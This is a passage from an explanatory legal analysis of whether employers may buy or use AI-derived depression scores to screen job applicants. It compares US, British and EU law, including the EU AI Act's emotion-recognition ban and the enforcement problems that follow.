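The Fair Credit Reporting Act, an older law, may be more useful. It regulates companies that compile reports on people for employers. An employer must tell the applicant that it will obtain a report, get written permission, and provide a copy before rejecting the applicant because of it. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission's staff treated a company that searched applicants' social media as subject to this law. The law would stop an employer from secretly buying a depression score, though it would not necessarily prevent the use of such scores. These duties would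 not apply to an employer that ran the software itself, because it would not be buying a report.

### What the EU AI Act bans and postpones

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to recruitment as well, and they interpret the medical exception narrowly. For example, a system for detecting burnout or depression at work is still forbidden. The guidelines are not binding, and a seller could argue that depression is an illness, not an emotion. But this defence would be risky, because the Act lists sadness as an emotion.

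A better defence is that the model does not use biometric data. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, meaning data produced by technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The Commission applies the same limit to the ban. The ban therefore covers models that analyse facial expressions, and would apply to a system like *MoodCapture*, which measured the positions of points on the face. The 2017 Instagram models used average colour, filters, likes and the number of faces. These are probably not biometric data about the person who posted the pictures, so the ban probably would not apply to such models.

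A separate ban on biometric categorisation doesn't fill this gap, because it doesn't cover health. It forbids systems that use biometric data to deduce someone's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation.

Systems that evaluate job candidates are legal but count as high-risk, whatever data they use. Their developers will have to manage risks, test accuracy and keep records, and employers will have to tell candidates that they are using such a system. These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

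The amendment also concerns bias testing. Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection* records a provisional agreement in May 2026 to let companies process special category data for this purpose. A tester can't find out whether a hiring tool rejects depressed people more often without knowing who is depressed, so some such permission is necessary. But it risks giving companies a reason to collect health data they would otherwise have to avoid. The Council had insisted on a standard of strict necessity.

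### One applicant and one purchased score

Suppose an employer with 200 staff is hiring an accounts clerk. Before the interviews, it pays a company to calculate a depression score from each applicant's public Instagram photographs, using colours, likes and face counts. One applicant has never been depressed but scores 0.71, above the cut-off of 0.5. The employer rejects her because of the score and sends a standard letter.

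| | United States | Great Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the employer obtain the score? | Probably not before an offer, because it is likely to count as a medical examination or inquiry | Almost certainly not without valid consent, and buying it may count as a forbidden health question | Almost certainly not without valid consent |
| May it reject her because of the score? | No, if it believes she is depressed now | Not if it believes the illness is substantial and long-term; otherwise she may have no discrimination claim | No under data law; discrimination law also requires a long-term condition |
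| Can she find out? | Yes, if the employer obeys the credit reporting law | Yes, by requesting her data | Yes, by requesting her data |

Her discrimination claim is clearest in the United States, where she needs to show only that the employer believed she had an impairment that was not both transitory and minor. In Britain and the EU, data protection law is more useful to her. She doesn't need to prove how long the manager thought her illness would last, because the company processed her health data without a valid exception.

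The AI Act adds little for now. Its ban on emotion recognition in the workplace probably doesn't apply, because the model uses no biometric data about her, and its duties for hiring systems don't start until December 2027. If the company switched to a model that analysed her facial expression, the ban would probably apply immediately.

If the report described her as healthy but at high risk of future depression, her discrimination claim would probably fail in Illinois or Florida, though the employer might still have broken the rules on medical inquiries. Her British discrimination claim would also be weak, but her data protection claim would hardly change, because a health forecast about a named person is still health data. If she had recurrent depression, her discrimination claims would be stronger in all three places because she could rely on an actual disability. An American court could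 also consider whether the score screens out depressed people.

### Proof and enforcement

These rights are hard to use if a rejection letter gives no reason. The EEOC's guide for people with mental health conditions says that many wait for an offer before asking for an accommodation, because illegal discrimination before that point is "very hard to prove". In the false cancer case, the employee could point to what his employer knew, a suspicious gap of only four days, and a manager's alleged reaction. An applicant screened out by software usually has no such evidence and may not even know the software exists.

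Time limits make this worse. An American worker or applicant must normally file a charge with the EEOC within 180 days of the alleged discrimination, or 300 days if a state or local discrimination law also covers the employer. An applicant who learns about a hidden score a year later may be too late, although courts sometimes extend the deadline for people who could not have known about it sooner.

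In Europe, a data request can uncover the evidence, but only if the person suspects something and the company answers honestly. The right to make these requests may also become weaker. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes a European Trade Union Institute study which concluded that the European Commission's proposal weakens employees' data protection rights. It cites Uber drivers who used data requests to defend their rights at work. The proposal would let companies refuse requests they consider abusive, including some that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. A company could raise that objection against an applicant gathering evidence for a discrimination claim.

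Regulators can investigate without a complaint. The maximum penalty is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover under the GDPR, whichever is higher, and €35 million or 7% for a banned AI system. Regulators do sometimes punish the misuse of sensitive data. The same netzpolitik.org page lists a record fine in 2026 for a Microsoft subsidiary over data from the gay dating app Grindr.

Fines are hard to collect from a company with no office in Europe. The American company Clearview AI built a face-recognition database from photographs it scraped from the web. Regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands each fined it at least €20 million, and France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied. Clearview maintains that the GDPR doesn't apply to it. A foreign seller of depression scores could argue the same, so regulators might do better to pursue its European customers,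 who have offices, bank accounts and hiring records in Europe.
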